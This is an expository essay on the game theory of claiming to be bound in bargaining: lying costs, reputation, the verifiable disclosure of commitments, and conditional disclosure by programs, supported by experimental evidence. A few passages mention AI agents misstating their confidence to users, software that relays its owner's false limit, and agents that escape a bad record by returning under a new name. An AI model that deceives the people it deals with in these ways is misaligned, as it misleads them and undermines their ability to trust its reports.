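Suppose some free speakers won't say they are bound, simply because it would be a lie. Let *h* be their share of all free speakers. Bound speakers and the remaining free ones make the claim, so the probability that a claimant is bound is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)).

If *p* is 0.1 and half of free speakers are honest, then 10 bound speakers and 45 free ones in every 100 make the claim. The claim raises the listener's belief that the speaker is bound from 10% to 18%, and the listener still refuses. In the demand game, the listener yields once that belief reaches 50%. This requires that no more than 10 of the 90 free speakers lie, so *h* must be at least 8/9. If *p* is 0.3, as many as 30 of the 70 free speakers can lie, so *h* must be at least 4/7. If *p* is 0.4, *h* must be at least 1/3.

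Honesty therefore helps most where true commitments are already common. If half of the free speakers are honest, the odds that a claimant is bound double, but this changes the listener's decision only if *p* was already at least 1/3. In a trade where one negotiator in ten is bound, nearly all the others would have to be honest for the listener to yield. Less honesty is needed when conflict is worse for both sides. If conflict leaves each side with −8, the listener yields once they believe there is at least a 1/10 chance that the speaker is bound. With one speaker in twenty bound, that requires only 53% of free speakers to be honest.

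### When everyone dislikes lying a little

In the formula, people either never lie or don't mind lying. Suppose instead that saying something false lowers every free speaker's payoff by the same amount *c*, between 0 and 1, however the listener reacts. Let *p* be 0.1 again. If the listener always yielded to the claim, every free speaker would lie, because the gain of 1 would exceed *c*, and the listener would be wrong to yield. If the listener never yielded, nobody would lie, so the claim would always be true and the listener would be wrong to refuse.

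In equilibrium, the listener yields with probability *c*, so the average gain from a lie exactly offsets the speaker's dislike of lying. One free speaker in nine lies, so the claim now raises the listener's belief that the speaker is bound from 10% to 50%. If *c* is 0.2, the listener yields to one claim in five, whereas it never yields when half of speakers are perfectly honest and the rest shameless. A slight reluctance to lie that everyone shares can therefore make the claim more effective than strong scruples in half the population. The benefit goes to bound speakers, who average 0.6 instead of 0. The listener still averages 1.8 because it is indifferent between yielding and not yielding when it hears the claim.

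### Inflated claims and listeners who discount them

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds lying costs to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the speaker's private information varies along a scale. Each message has a literal meaning, and the speaker's lying cost rises as that meaning gets further from the truth.

Suppose a speaker's resolve lies between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener to concede 0.1 more than that resolve justifies but loses utility equal to the square of any exaggeration. Kartik's equations then imply that, except near the bottom of the scale, speakers with resolve up to about 0.86 claim roughly 0.1 more than the truth. The listener expects this and subtracts it, so these speakers bear the loss from lying without deceiving anyone. A speaker with resolve 0.5 says 0.6 and gets a concession of 0.5. Truthfully saying 0.5 would get only about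 0.4, because speakers with resolve 0.4 also say 0.5.

Speakers above 0.86 all claim the maximum because they can't claim anything higher, and the listener concedes about 0.93 to each. Without lying costs, the same bias allowed only two distinct messages, so lying costs make talk much more informative. But Kartik proved that when the truth is the least costly message for each speaker, some pooling on the highest claims remains however large the lying costs are. As those costs shrink toward zero, nearly everyone makes extremely inflated claims.

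The statement "I cannot move at all" is at the top of the scale, where negotiators with different limits pool by making the same claim. A negotiator who says "I could go to $1.80 but no further" may therefore tell a listener more, even after the listener discounts the claim as usual, than one who claims to have no room at all.

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran an experiment in which senders could use costless messages, visibly burn money, or do both. Senders preferred the costless messages. When the two sides' interests moved further apart, those messages tended to break down, and senders with high values began burning money to back up their words. Kartik's model fitted the results best.

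Casella, Kartik and colleagues, in *Communication in context*, measured directly how much people inflate their claims. A sender made a nonbinding offer of how much of $10 to give a receiver. The receiver then either let the sender divide the money or declined, in which case each got $2. In a second version, two senders made offers and the receiver could choose between them.

In the laboratory, competition between senders raised the average offer from $4.90 to $5.90. It did not significantly raise what senders handed over, what receivers expected to get, or how often receivers agreed to play. Sole senders rarely offered $6, and more than half of those offers left the receiver with nothing. Offers of $6 were common under competition, and fewer than a fifth of them left the receiver with nothing. On average, senders who offered $6 under competition handed over about as much as those who offered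 $5 without it. Online, senders inflated their offers less and receivers took them more literally.

Receivers who know the local custom can correct for this kind of inflation, but newcomers may trust an ordinary offer too much or too little. A claim to be bound is harder to correct because it is either true or false, with no amount for the listener to adjust. Listeners can only believe such claims less often, and speakers can respond only by looking for stronger words.

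### How much people dislike lying

Uri Gneezy's 2005 deception game is a standard test of lying to another person. One player knows which of two options pays the other player more and sends a true or false message about it. The other player then chooses an option. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, found that Gneezy's data fit a simple division between people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the result. Their own experiments did not rule it out. *h* is based on this division. If it holds, raising the reward for a lie that is already profitable won't make more people lie.

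Other researchers doubt that people divide so clearly into those who lie and those who don't. *Preferences for Truthfulness* (Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, 2013) found that truthfulness varies within individuals as well as between them. *Who never tells a lie?* (Vanberg, 2015) disputes an earlier experiment's evidence that many people refuse to tell even a lie that would benefit everyone involved.

The largest body of evidence comes from a simpler task, in which people privately roll a die or flip a coin, report the result and receive more money for higher reports. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 such studies, covering more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. Nobody could catch an individual liar, yet subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a coin flip, that average would mean roughly a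 quarter of the people who lost said they had won.

If free speakers in the demand game behaved the same way, *h* would be about 3/4, and the listener should yield to a claim of being bound whenever *p* is at least 1/5. But a false report in these studies usually costs only the experimenter money, while a lie in the demand game reduces the listener's payoff by 1. That difference may not matter much, since behavior was very similar in nearly a dozen studies where the money came from another subject.

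In new experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that *h* depends on how often the claim would be true. Subjects drew from an urn, and when the share of winning draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who falsely reported a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. This is probably because people want to be seen as honest as well as to be honest, and a claim to have won is less suspicious when most people win.

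Free speakers may lie more readily where real commitments are common, which would work against the lesson of the formula. Suppose *h* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.4. At the higher *p*, the claim raises the listener's belief to 57%, instead of the 77% it would reach if *h* had stayed at 0.8. The listener still yields at 57%, whereas at *p* = 0.1 the claim raises the belief to only 36%, even with the higher *h*.

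Real bargainers also talk in sentences, while most laboratory senders choose a number from a list. Minozzi and Woon (2024), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, suspected that this restriction had made subjects look more informative. In their game, a sender saw a number between −100 and 100 and wanted the receiver's guess to be too high by either 40 or 80. When the sender wanted it to be 80 too high, messages should convey nothing in equilibrium.

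The results contradicted their suspicion. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's guess was 0.47 when senders could only pick a number and 0.64 when they could write whatever they liked. Players earned more with free text, although senders got most of the gain. The experiment had only 74 subjects in six sessions, but it does not support the idea that people stop telling the truth once they can choose their own words.

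### Promises and threats

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the wish to keep one's word from the wish not to disappoint people. Pairs of students exchanged messages, and a computer then made one student in each pair the dictator. The dictator could keep €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. Most had promised the generous choice. Before choosing, half of the dictators got a new partner and could read what someone else had promised that person. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so they expected as much as partners who hadn't been switched.

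Dictators who still had their original partner kept their promise 73% of the time. Those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else chose generously 54% of the time, about as often as dictators who had made no promise. People evidently feel bound much more by their own promises than by the expectations that promises create in others.

Threats turn out to be weaker than promises. *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson 2004) reports a Stockholm experiment in which a seller could spend 60 kronor to create 100 kronor, and a buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, neither received any of the 100 and the seller lost the 60. When buyers could send a message beforehand, ten won an investment with an explicit promise, and all ten kept their promises. When sellers could send one, nine threatened to reject any offer below a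 stated amount. Five buyers offered less anyway, and only one of the five sellers who received these offers carried out the threat. One seller who had threatened to refuse less than 80 accepted 30.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by adding a dislike of unequal outcomes to a personal cost of breaking one's word. Both motives favor keeping a promise to share fairly, because doing so makes the outcome more equal. Carrying out the threat leaves the seller 60 kronor behind the buyer, so the two motives conflict. With a moderate dislike of inequality, a cost of 30 kronor for breaking one's word raises the lowest offer a seller can credibly insist on by only 10 kronor. The same cost raises the offer a buyer can credibly promise by up to 60 kronor, though never beyond an equal split of the profit.

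These sellers were announcing what they would do, whereas someone who claims a commitment is saying that they are already bound. A dislike of lying that is too weak to make people carry out threats can still stop many of them from inventing commitments, which helps the listener. In the demand game, a free speaker whose threat has been refused loses 2 by carrying it out, and so will do it only if their dislike of lying outweighs that loss. Falsely claiming to be bound gains the speaker at most 1, so a dislike of lying equivalent to a loss of 1 is enough to deter the claim.

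A taste for fairness also discourages lying, because a successful lie leaves the speaker with 3 and the listener with 1. A speaker who counts each unit of advantage over the listener as a loss of 0.25 gains only 0.5 from the lie, and one who counts it as a loss of 0.5 or more gains nothing. Ellingsen and Johannesson use earlier estimates that 40% of people are in the second group. But speakers in real disputes often believe they deserve the larger share.

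People who dislike lying may also not regard a bluff as a lie. A poker player who bluffs can be strictly honest away from the table, and a negotiator may likewise think of a false "this is my limit" as a bluff. Speakers in the Pittsburgh chicken experiment acted against their own messages almost half the time.

### Higher stakes and tougher negotiators

In the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, the most a subject could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and larger sums hardly changed behavior. This suggests that dislike of lying may hold up in small bargains, but the studies didn't test stakes as large as the price of a house. Their subjects also had no opponent. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments that includes games between a sender and a receiver, found that larger rewards increase dishonesty in strategic games. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017)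 found the same effect in solitary tasks once subjects stopped worrying about exposure.

A fixed lying cost is a weaker deterrent when the prize is larger. If every payoff in the demand game is multiplied by 1,000 while *c* stays at 0.2, the listener yields to one claim in 5,000 instead of one in five, because any higher rate would make lying worthwhile for every free speaker.

Delegation weakens the dislike of lying by separating the person who speaks from the person who knows the truth. A house buyer who would pay $20,000 can tell an agent that the limit is $16,000, and the agent can repeat the falsehood without lying. Software that passes on its owner's stated limit can do the same, even if it has been trained to be honest. Vanberg's experiment with switched dictators suggests a similar gap when one person makes a promise and another has to act on it. Having the client observe the negotiator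 may not reduce lying either. In *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, van de Ven and Villeval (2015) added to Gneezy's game an observer who gained when the sender gained. Senders lied just as much when the observer knew who they were, and even when the observer could expose the lie to the receiver.

Selection may weaken this source of credibility the most, and the evidence on honesty covers it least. Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could choose to take part after learning the rules, as people do when they choose careers in negotiation. If listeners yield to claims of being bound, a free negotiator who will lie gets 3 and an honest one gets 2, so clients have a reason to hire the liar. Suppose 75 of every 100 candidates are honest, and clients hire all 25 who will lie but only 15 of the honest ones. Among the negotiators a listener meets, *h* is then 3/8 instead of 3/4, and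 the listener should yield only if *p* is at least 38%, compared with 20% if clients had hired at random.

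## Reputation for truthful claims

A client who hires a liar may gain from the first deal, but later listeners may hear about the lie. Because being believed helps in future deals, even a speaker who doesn't mind lying can have a reason to be honest.

Suppose the demand game repeats, and in each round the speaker has a one in ten chance of being bound, regardless of earlier rounds. As in the single game, the speaker averages 2.1 a round if it claims to be bound only when it is and listeners believe it, and 1.8 if listeners always refuse, so credibility is worth 0.3 a round.

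A successful lie gains 1 immediately. Let *d* be the chance that the lie comes out, after which nobody believes the speaker again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower if the speaker is impatient or if the dealings may end. All future rounds together then count as much as δ/(1 − δ) rounds today, and the speaker stays honest if

0.3 · *d* · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

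| Chance that a lie comes out | Future rounds needed to outweigh the gain | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| 1/2 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 1/10 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 1/100 | 333 | 0.997 |

A union that bargains with the same employer every year could easily meet the first requirement. To meet the third, it would have to value next year's gains almost as highly as this year's and be nearly certain that the company will survive.

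A speaker that is rarely bound gains less from being believed. If it is bound in only one round in 100, losing credibility lowers its payoff by 0.03 a round, so even when a lie is certain to be exposed, the loss takes 33 rounds to outweigh the gain from lying. If the speaker is bound more than half the time, listeners who ignore its claims will yield anyway, so being disbelieved does not punish it.

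A reputation for truthful claims depends on four conditions. The speaker must keep a lasting identity, because a speaker that can return under a new name, as a software agent might, can leave a bad record behind. Later listeners must have access to earlier listeners' records. Lies must be discovered often enough, and the speaker must be patient. Feltovich tested the value of records in a trust game, where an investor decides whether to hand money to someone who could keep all the returns. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see the other person's previous decision, whereas a costless message had little effect.

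Listeners must also be willing to keep ignoring a known liar, which lowers their own payoff too. In the repeated demand game, the listener averages 1.9 a round with an honest speaker and 1.8 with one it ignores. After a lie comes out, both would gain by agreeing to start afresh, and a speaker that expects forgiveness has less reason to be honest. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies this problem in long relationships where the listener has no other source of advice, such as that between a politician and a senior official. If punishments have to survive this temptation to renegotiate, the listener's payoff always falls short, by some minimum amount, of the best that repeated play could otherwise support.

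### A bluff that works is never tested

Listeners discover many lies by acting on them. A buyer who trusts a seller's description of a phone takes it home and finds the fault. But a listener who believes a commitment claim yields, and so never learns what the speaker would have done after a refusal. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models AI agents that may misstate their confidence to users, points out that most work on reputation assumes the listener learns about the speaker regardless of what the listener does. That assumption fails for commitment claims, because true claims and successful bluffs both end in a concession.

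The chance of exposure therefore depends largely on outside evidence. For example, an instruction may leak, or a board that supposedly couldn't meet for months may approve a different deal the next day. The speaker can often explain such evidence away by saying that the limit has since changed. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), an experiment on experts who advise investors, found that reputation reduced the lies investors could detect afterwards but had no effect on deniable ones.

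A clean record can therefore be misleading. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of used phones who has a public honesty score. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is poor and falls when someone detects a false claim. Undetected lies leave it unchanged. If the seller lies about a fraction *u* of its poor phones, and a fraction γ of those lies come out, the score settles at

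(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + γ*u*).

A seller that lies half the time and is caught in one lie out of ten ends up with a score of 0.91, although its true honesty rate is 0.5. Suppose a free speaker in the demand game has the same habits and score. A listener who mistook the score for the speaker's true honesty rate would think a claim had a 55% chance of being true and would yield, when the real chance is 18%.

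Listeners who know how rarely lies are discovered can infer the true rate of lying from the reputation score. Arcaklioglu and Eksin found that when the score adjusts slowly, a seller facing such buyers gains nothing by managing its reputation. It does best by always telling the truth or always lying, depending on how much the buyers fear getting a bad phone.

Listeners could also test claims by refusing some at random. But if testing keeps speakers honest, every tested claim is true, so every test ends in conflict and the listener loses 1. What a test reveals is useful only in later encounters, so a listener who expects to meet the speaker only once has no reason to run one.

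Counting claims takes less effort than verifying them. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, under the heading "Lies and Quotas", describe a project manager who reports to a chief executive every month on whether a project is strong. When the manager's interests differ too much from the executive's, the executive ignores a single report. The slides then cover what changes over the long run.

One possible solution is for listeners to ration the claims they honor. Suppose they know that the speaker is bound in about ten rounds in 100, and agree to honor ten claims in every 100 rounds. A claim is worth 3 to a bound speaker and only 1 to a free one, and each claim used leaves one fewer for later, so a patient speaker saves its claims for rounds when it is bound. If it is bound fewer than ten times in a set of 100 rounds, it will use the leftover claims to lie, but on average nearly nine of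 the ten claims will be true. Listeners don't have to find out whether any particular claim was false, but they do need a shared count, a good estimate of how often the speaker is bound, and the discipline to honor the last few claims, which are the most suspect.

### Building trust and spending it

A speaker may also tell the truth only until a lie becomes valuable enough. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services, which can support long relationships without a binding contract, but at some point they may gain more by exploiting their reputation than by keeping it.

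The demand game shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two rounds, with payoffs ten times as large in the second. Nine speakers in ten never lie, the tenth lies whenever doing so raises its total payoff, and listeners discover every lie before the next round. In the second round, a dishonest speaker who hasn't been caught lying can expect 30, because listeners will believe it whether or not it is bound. One who has been caught can expect only 18. The dishonest speaker therefore tells the truth in the first round, giving up a gain of 1, and lies in the second.

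The listener learns nothing from the clean record, because honest and dishonest speakers behave the same way in the first round. In the second round, a claim is true 53% of the time, just enough for the listener to yield.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a game like Sobel's in which one period mattered much more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, senders whose interests opposed the receiver's told the truth until that period and then lied. This earned more on average than the other strategies the researchers observed. Most receivers who had seen no earlier lie were not cautious in the key period.

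Alternating between building up a reputation score and exploiting it can be more profitable when the stakes vary over time. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller who alternates earns no more than one who holds the score steady, provided that the score adjusts slowly. But in their simulations, sellers earned more by alternating when demand was seasonal, because they could save their credibility for the busy months.

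Liars can stay credible for longer when honest people are sometimes wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to financial insiders with imperfect information. Because a false forecast might have been an honest mistake, an insider can mislead investors repeatedly without their ever fully finding out.

### When honest speakers avoid the truth

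Concern for reputation can also make honest people less truthful. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants. But the decision maker suspects she may be a biased adviser, who would always push for the same decision. The adviser receives a signal that is usually correct and reports 0 or 1, where 1 is the report that biased advisers favor. The decision maker acts, learns the truth, and later asks for her advice again.

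Suppose half of advisers are biased and always report 1, and signals are right three-quarters of the time. If an unbiased adviser truthfully reports 1 and turns out to be right, the decision maker's estimate of the chance that she is unbiased still falls from 50% to 43%, because biased advisers give that report more often. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 20%. Reporting 0 would prove that she was unbiased.

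She therefore has a reason to report 0 even when she believes 1, so that the decision maker will listen to her later. Morris proved that if later decisions matter enough, the adviser conveys no information in the first period. Everyone can lose from this, although the same concern for reputation can restrain biased advisers and help the decision maker identify them.

Dishonest speakers likewise favor the claim "I am bound." Suppose again that nine speakers in ten are honest and that each speaker is bound in one round in ten, but now lies are never discovered and dishonest speakers make the claim in every round. Of the 19 claims per 100 speakers, nine come from honest speakers. An honest speaker's truthful claim therefore lowers the listener's confidence in its honesty from 90% to 47%. If the speaker is bound in the next round too and says so, the listener will think the second claim has only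 a 17% chance of being true, and will refuse. A speaker that expects to need its credibility for something bigger may prefer not to mention a real commitment now.

Morris notes that reputation can enforce honesty if advisers have perfect information or can prove afterwards what they knew. Speakers in the demand game know whether they are bound, but reputation can keep them honest only if the listener eventually learns this too.

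### A reputation for fighting

Speakers can also build a reputation for toughness, which depends on what they do after a refusal and not on whether they told the truth. The standard example is a chain store facing possible competitors in one town after another, a version of the entry-deterrence game that Tingley and Walter used. An ordinary chain loses money by fighting, and in the last town there is nobody left to deter, so it won't fight there. It then has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

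*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small amount of doubt about the chain's payoffs. If a few chains prefer to fight, an ordinary chain can gain by fighting early competitors so that later ones mistake it for one of those few. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed a similar theory in the same year.

A speaker can gain more from a reputation for toughness than from one for honesty. In the repeated demand game, if a free speaker fights after a refusal and this convinces all later listeners that it always fights, it loses 2 in that round and then gets 3 in every later one, compared with 2.1 for an honest speaker. The listener gets 1 a round instead of 1.9. The two reputations also conflict, because an honest speaker's silence shows the listener when it is safe to refuse, and a tough speaker can never show that.

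A liar can even fight to protect its reputation for honesty. If a listener refuses to give in to a false claim, backing down reveals the lie, but fighting makes the claim look true. Fighting lowers the liar's payoff by 2 now and preserves 0.3 in each later round, so it is worthwhile if δ is above about 0.87. Patient speakers, whom reputation should keep honest, are therefore also the most willing to fight to hide a lie.

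Random tests are much less useful if liars fight when refused. A liar then gains 1 when the listener yields and loses 2 when the listener refuses, so listeners would have to refuse at least one claim in three to deter lying.

A reputation for toughness also depends on resolve lasting. Sartori (2016) found in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* that when a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes, its past behavior doesn't influence later challengers. But some chance of change encourages states to build reputations, because a state that expects to become less resolute can use its reputation later. A reputation for honesty is less vulnerable to such changes. A state that was bound last year may not be bound now, but a record of claiming to be bound only when it was would still help a listener interpret its current claim.

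### Leaders and states

Sartori's earlier book, *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), applies the idea of a reputation for honesty to international disputes. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to convince opponents in later disputes. States often concede issues they care less about instead of bluffing, so that others will believe them on more important ones. In the demand game, this corresponds to accepting 2 in an ordinary round to protect one's credibility for a much larger one.

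Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also trace credibility to the future gains from an honest record, but ask whether the record belongs to the leader or the country. Replacing a leader caught bluffing restores credibility only if the record belongs to the leader, and in that case citizens have a reason to do it. In the repeated demand game, a country averages 1.8 a round under a discredited leader and 2.1 under a credible replacement. The leader may care far more about losing office than about the country's 0.3 a round. If losing office is as bad for the leader as losing 10, a one in ten chance of exposure and removal is enough to offset the gain from a lie. Guisinger and Smith therefore predict that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home.

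In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whom or what a reputation attaches to, although they studied resolve rather than honesty. They gave 1,804 Americans a scenario in which country A had either stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes with country B. Participants then estimated how likely A was to stand firm in a new dispute. On average, a history of standing firm raised the estimate from 35% to 80%.

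When A's leader had complete control of foreign policy, the history raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in power and by 28 points if a new one had taken over. Reputation evidently attached to both the country and the leader, and the leader's share was larger when the leader had more control. In a second experiment, about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, a history of standing firm raised estimates of Iran's resolve from 32% to 66%, and the leader's share was smaller than in the first experiment.

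These participants were ordinary citizens, and the researchers told them exactly what had happened before. Studies of real international crises have found less evidence that governments reason this way. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Renshon and colleagues also cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found a great deal of evidence that leaders worry about their own reputations but little that they judge an opponent's resolve by its past behavior. Daryl Press similarly found that leaders relied on the current balance of power and interests.

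The documents may understate the effect of reputation. Renshon and colleagues point out that officials seldom write down assumptions they all share, and that past behavior may affect their judgments of an opponent's interests. States also choose their disputes with reputations in mind. If a government with a poor reputation avoids confrontations where that reputation would hurt it, the disputes that do occur will make reputation look unimportant.

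Foreign observers can also judge a leader's resolve from decisions at home. Goldfien and Joseph argue in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a domestic choice can reveal as much about resolve as a past decision to fight, or more, if its costs resemble those of war and the leader cares enough about the outcome. A leader is less likely to make such a choice just to impress foreigners, because the domestic consequences matter too much.

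## What happens to bare claims when real commitments can be proved

Reputation can restrain only a speaker who expects to bargain again, but proof of a commitment works even in a single encounter. When proof is possible, a listener should also think differently of speakers who offer none.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) used a seller of boxed apples to explain why a seller whose claims can be checked discloses everything. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The buyer can count them after the sale, so the seller guarantees whatever is on the label and cannot lie, but can still be vague. Suppose the seller writes "at least six". If the box held seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning,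 the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and states the exact number.

Economists call this process unraveling. Sellers with the fullest boxes label them first, which lowers what buyers expect from the unlabeled ones. Sellers with the next-fullest boxes then have a reason to label theirs, and so on down to the empty boxes. Grossman showed that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist who will never see the buyer again. He added that if a seller makes a claim but won't guarantee it, buyers will assume it is a lie and respond as if the seller had said nothing.

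In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who can show or conceal facts but cannot falsify them. The buyer orders more when the product looks better. In equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming the product is as bad as the salesman's report allows, and the salesman discloses everything relevant.

Suppose that *p* is 0.1 and every bound speaker in the demand game can prove that it is bound without reducing its payoff. Without proof, the listener refuses everyone, so a bound speaker gets 0. With proof it gets 3, so all 10 bound speakers in every 100 show their proof. The other 90, who are free, may still say "I am bound", but making the claim without proof now shows the listener that the speaker is free, whereas the same claim leaves the listener's belief at *p* when nobody can prove anything.

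At *p* = 0.6, the listener yields to everyone even without proof, so bound speakers already get 3 and don't need to prove anything. But a bound speaker who sees even a slight chance of refusal will show proof as a precaution, since it is costless, and each one who does makes the remaining claims less believable. Once more than 20 of the 60 bound speakers show proof, most of the remaining claims are false and the listener refuses them. If all 60 show it, the average across all speakers falls from 3 to 2.6, because free speakers can no longer pass as bound. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that being able to disclose evidence can leave a speaker worse off in some equilibria.

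### When only some bound speakers have proof

Let *r* be the share of bound speakers who can prove that they are bound. If they all do so and everyone else makes the bare claim, the probability that a bare claim comes from a bound speaker is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9, 54 of every 100 speakers show proof. That leaves 6 bound speakers and 40 free ones making the bare claim, so it is true 13% of the time instead of 60%, and a listener who would have yielded now refuses.

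| Share of bound speakers with proof | Bare claims that are true | Listener's response to a bare claim | Conflicts per 100 encounters | Listener's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Yields | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 53% | Yields | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 43% | Refuses | 30 | 1.10 |
| 9/10 | 13% | Refuses | 6 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0% | Refuses | 0 | 1.40 |

When the listener stops yielding to bare claims, each bluffer loses 1 and each bound speaker without proof loses 3. The availability of proof makes no difference while *r* is below 1/3. Just above 1/3 it becomes dangerous, because the listener starts refusing bare claims while nearly 40 in every 100 speakers are bound and can't prove it.

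This harm arises only where bare claims used to work. At *p* = 0.1 the listener was already refusing everyone, so giving proof to nine of the ten bound speakers cuts the number of conflicts from ten to one and makes nobody worse off. The harm also depends on how bad conflict is. If conflict leaves each side with −8, the threshold for yielding is only 10%, so the listener would still yield to bare claims at *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9. The listener would start refusing them only if about 93% of bound speakers had proof.

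### Where unraveling stops

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings. He answered that managers sometimes have no information, and investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news.

The same thing can happen with unions. Suppose the longest strike a union can sustain is equally likely to be any length up to 50 weeks, and half of unions have accounts that prove how long they could last. The longer management expects a union to last, the more it concedes. Unions whose accounts show less than about 21 weeks then hide them, so management can't distinguish them from unions that have no accounts. It assumes that unions showing no accounts could last about 21 weeks on average. If nine unions in ten had accounts, the cutoff would fall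 to about 12 weeks.

A bound speaker without proof would therefore like to explain why no proof could exist, perhaps because it received its instructions by telephone. If the listener could verify that explanation, and it were equally likely to apply to free speakers, the listener's belief would return to *p*. But a free speaker can also claim that it received its instructions by telephone.

Proof may also cost too much. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to take a patient through years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is much quicker to say, but too vague to verify. In the demand game, a bound speaker facing certain refusal would accept any cost up to 3 to prove its commitment. At *p* = 0.6, however, even a small cost helps preserve the custom of yielding without proof, because a bound speaker who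 expects the listener to yield would gain nothing by proving its commitment.

Sometimes the evidence also reveals something that the speaker needs to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 thinks country 2's army is probably weak, so it makes an offer that a strong country 2 would reject. Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If country 1 would gain 2 units from a surprise attack on the right site and lose 3 from an attack on the wrong one, it won't attack while it has to guess, but it will once it knows. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection and fight a war that both sides would rather avoid. Cryptography can sometimes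 let a speaker prove one fact without revealing the other, and *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes ways to commit to hidden rules so that others can detect any departure from them.

Unraveling also requires listeners to draw the right conclusion from missing evidence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as the theory predicts for the early steps of unraveling. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, and those who withheld information had good reason to expect that it would work.

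In the demand game, ignoring the missing proof would keep bluffing profitable. At *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9, a listener who makes this mistake yields to a bare claim and gets 1, but would average 1.74 by refusing. Bluffers gain from the mistake, and so do bound speakers who have no proof, because only a gullible listener will believe them.

People seem to understand the difference between a claim with proof and one without. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017) ran an experiment with 384 subjects whose incentives closely match those of the demand game. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for correctly guessing the color of the ball drawn, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. This is like a game where *p* is 1/3 and the listener should yield when the probability is above 1/2. Senders chose a messaging plan that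 receivers could see, but in the versions closest to ordinary talk, senders could secretly change the message four times out of five after seeing the ball.

When senders could say anything, receivers who got the message "red" guessed that the ball was red 37% of the time, compared with 97% when the rules allowed only a true message or none. The correlation between the ball's color and the guess was 0.09 under the first rule and 0.80 under the second; the theory predicts 0 and 1, respectively. Because the second correlation was below 1, hiding bad news may still sometimes work.

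### Disclosing only to those who will not exploit it

In the war example, country 2 would admit the inspectors if it could be sure that country 1 would not attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other players' devices. The device determines both its owner's action and whether to reveal the owner's private information. Country 2's device can admit inspectors only if country 1's device will offer an acceptable split and leave the weak point alone. If country 1 submits anything else, country 2's device reveals nothing and punishes country 1.

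DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as they could secure against the others' punishment. These outcomes include the efficient ones, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Players need a shared source of random numbers but no mediator. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome they will choose, so they could still clash over how to divide the gains.

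They also constructed a program that works even if the other players don't submit an identical copy. It simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose and cooperate. Programs that simulate each other could run forever, so with a small probability ε, each cooperates without checking. This makes them slightly exploitable. If ε is 1%, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

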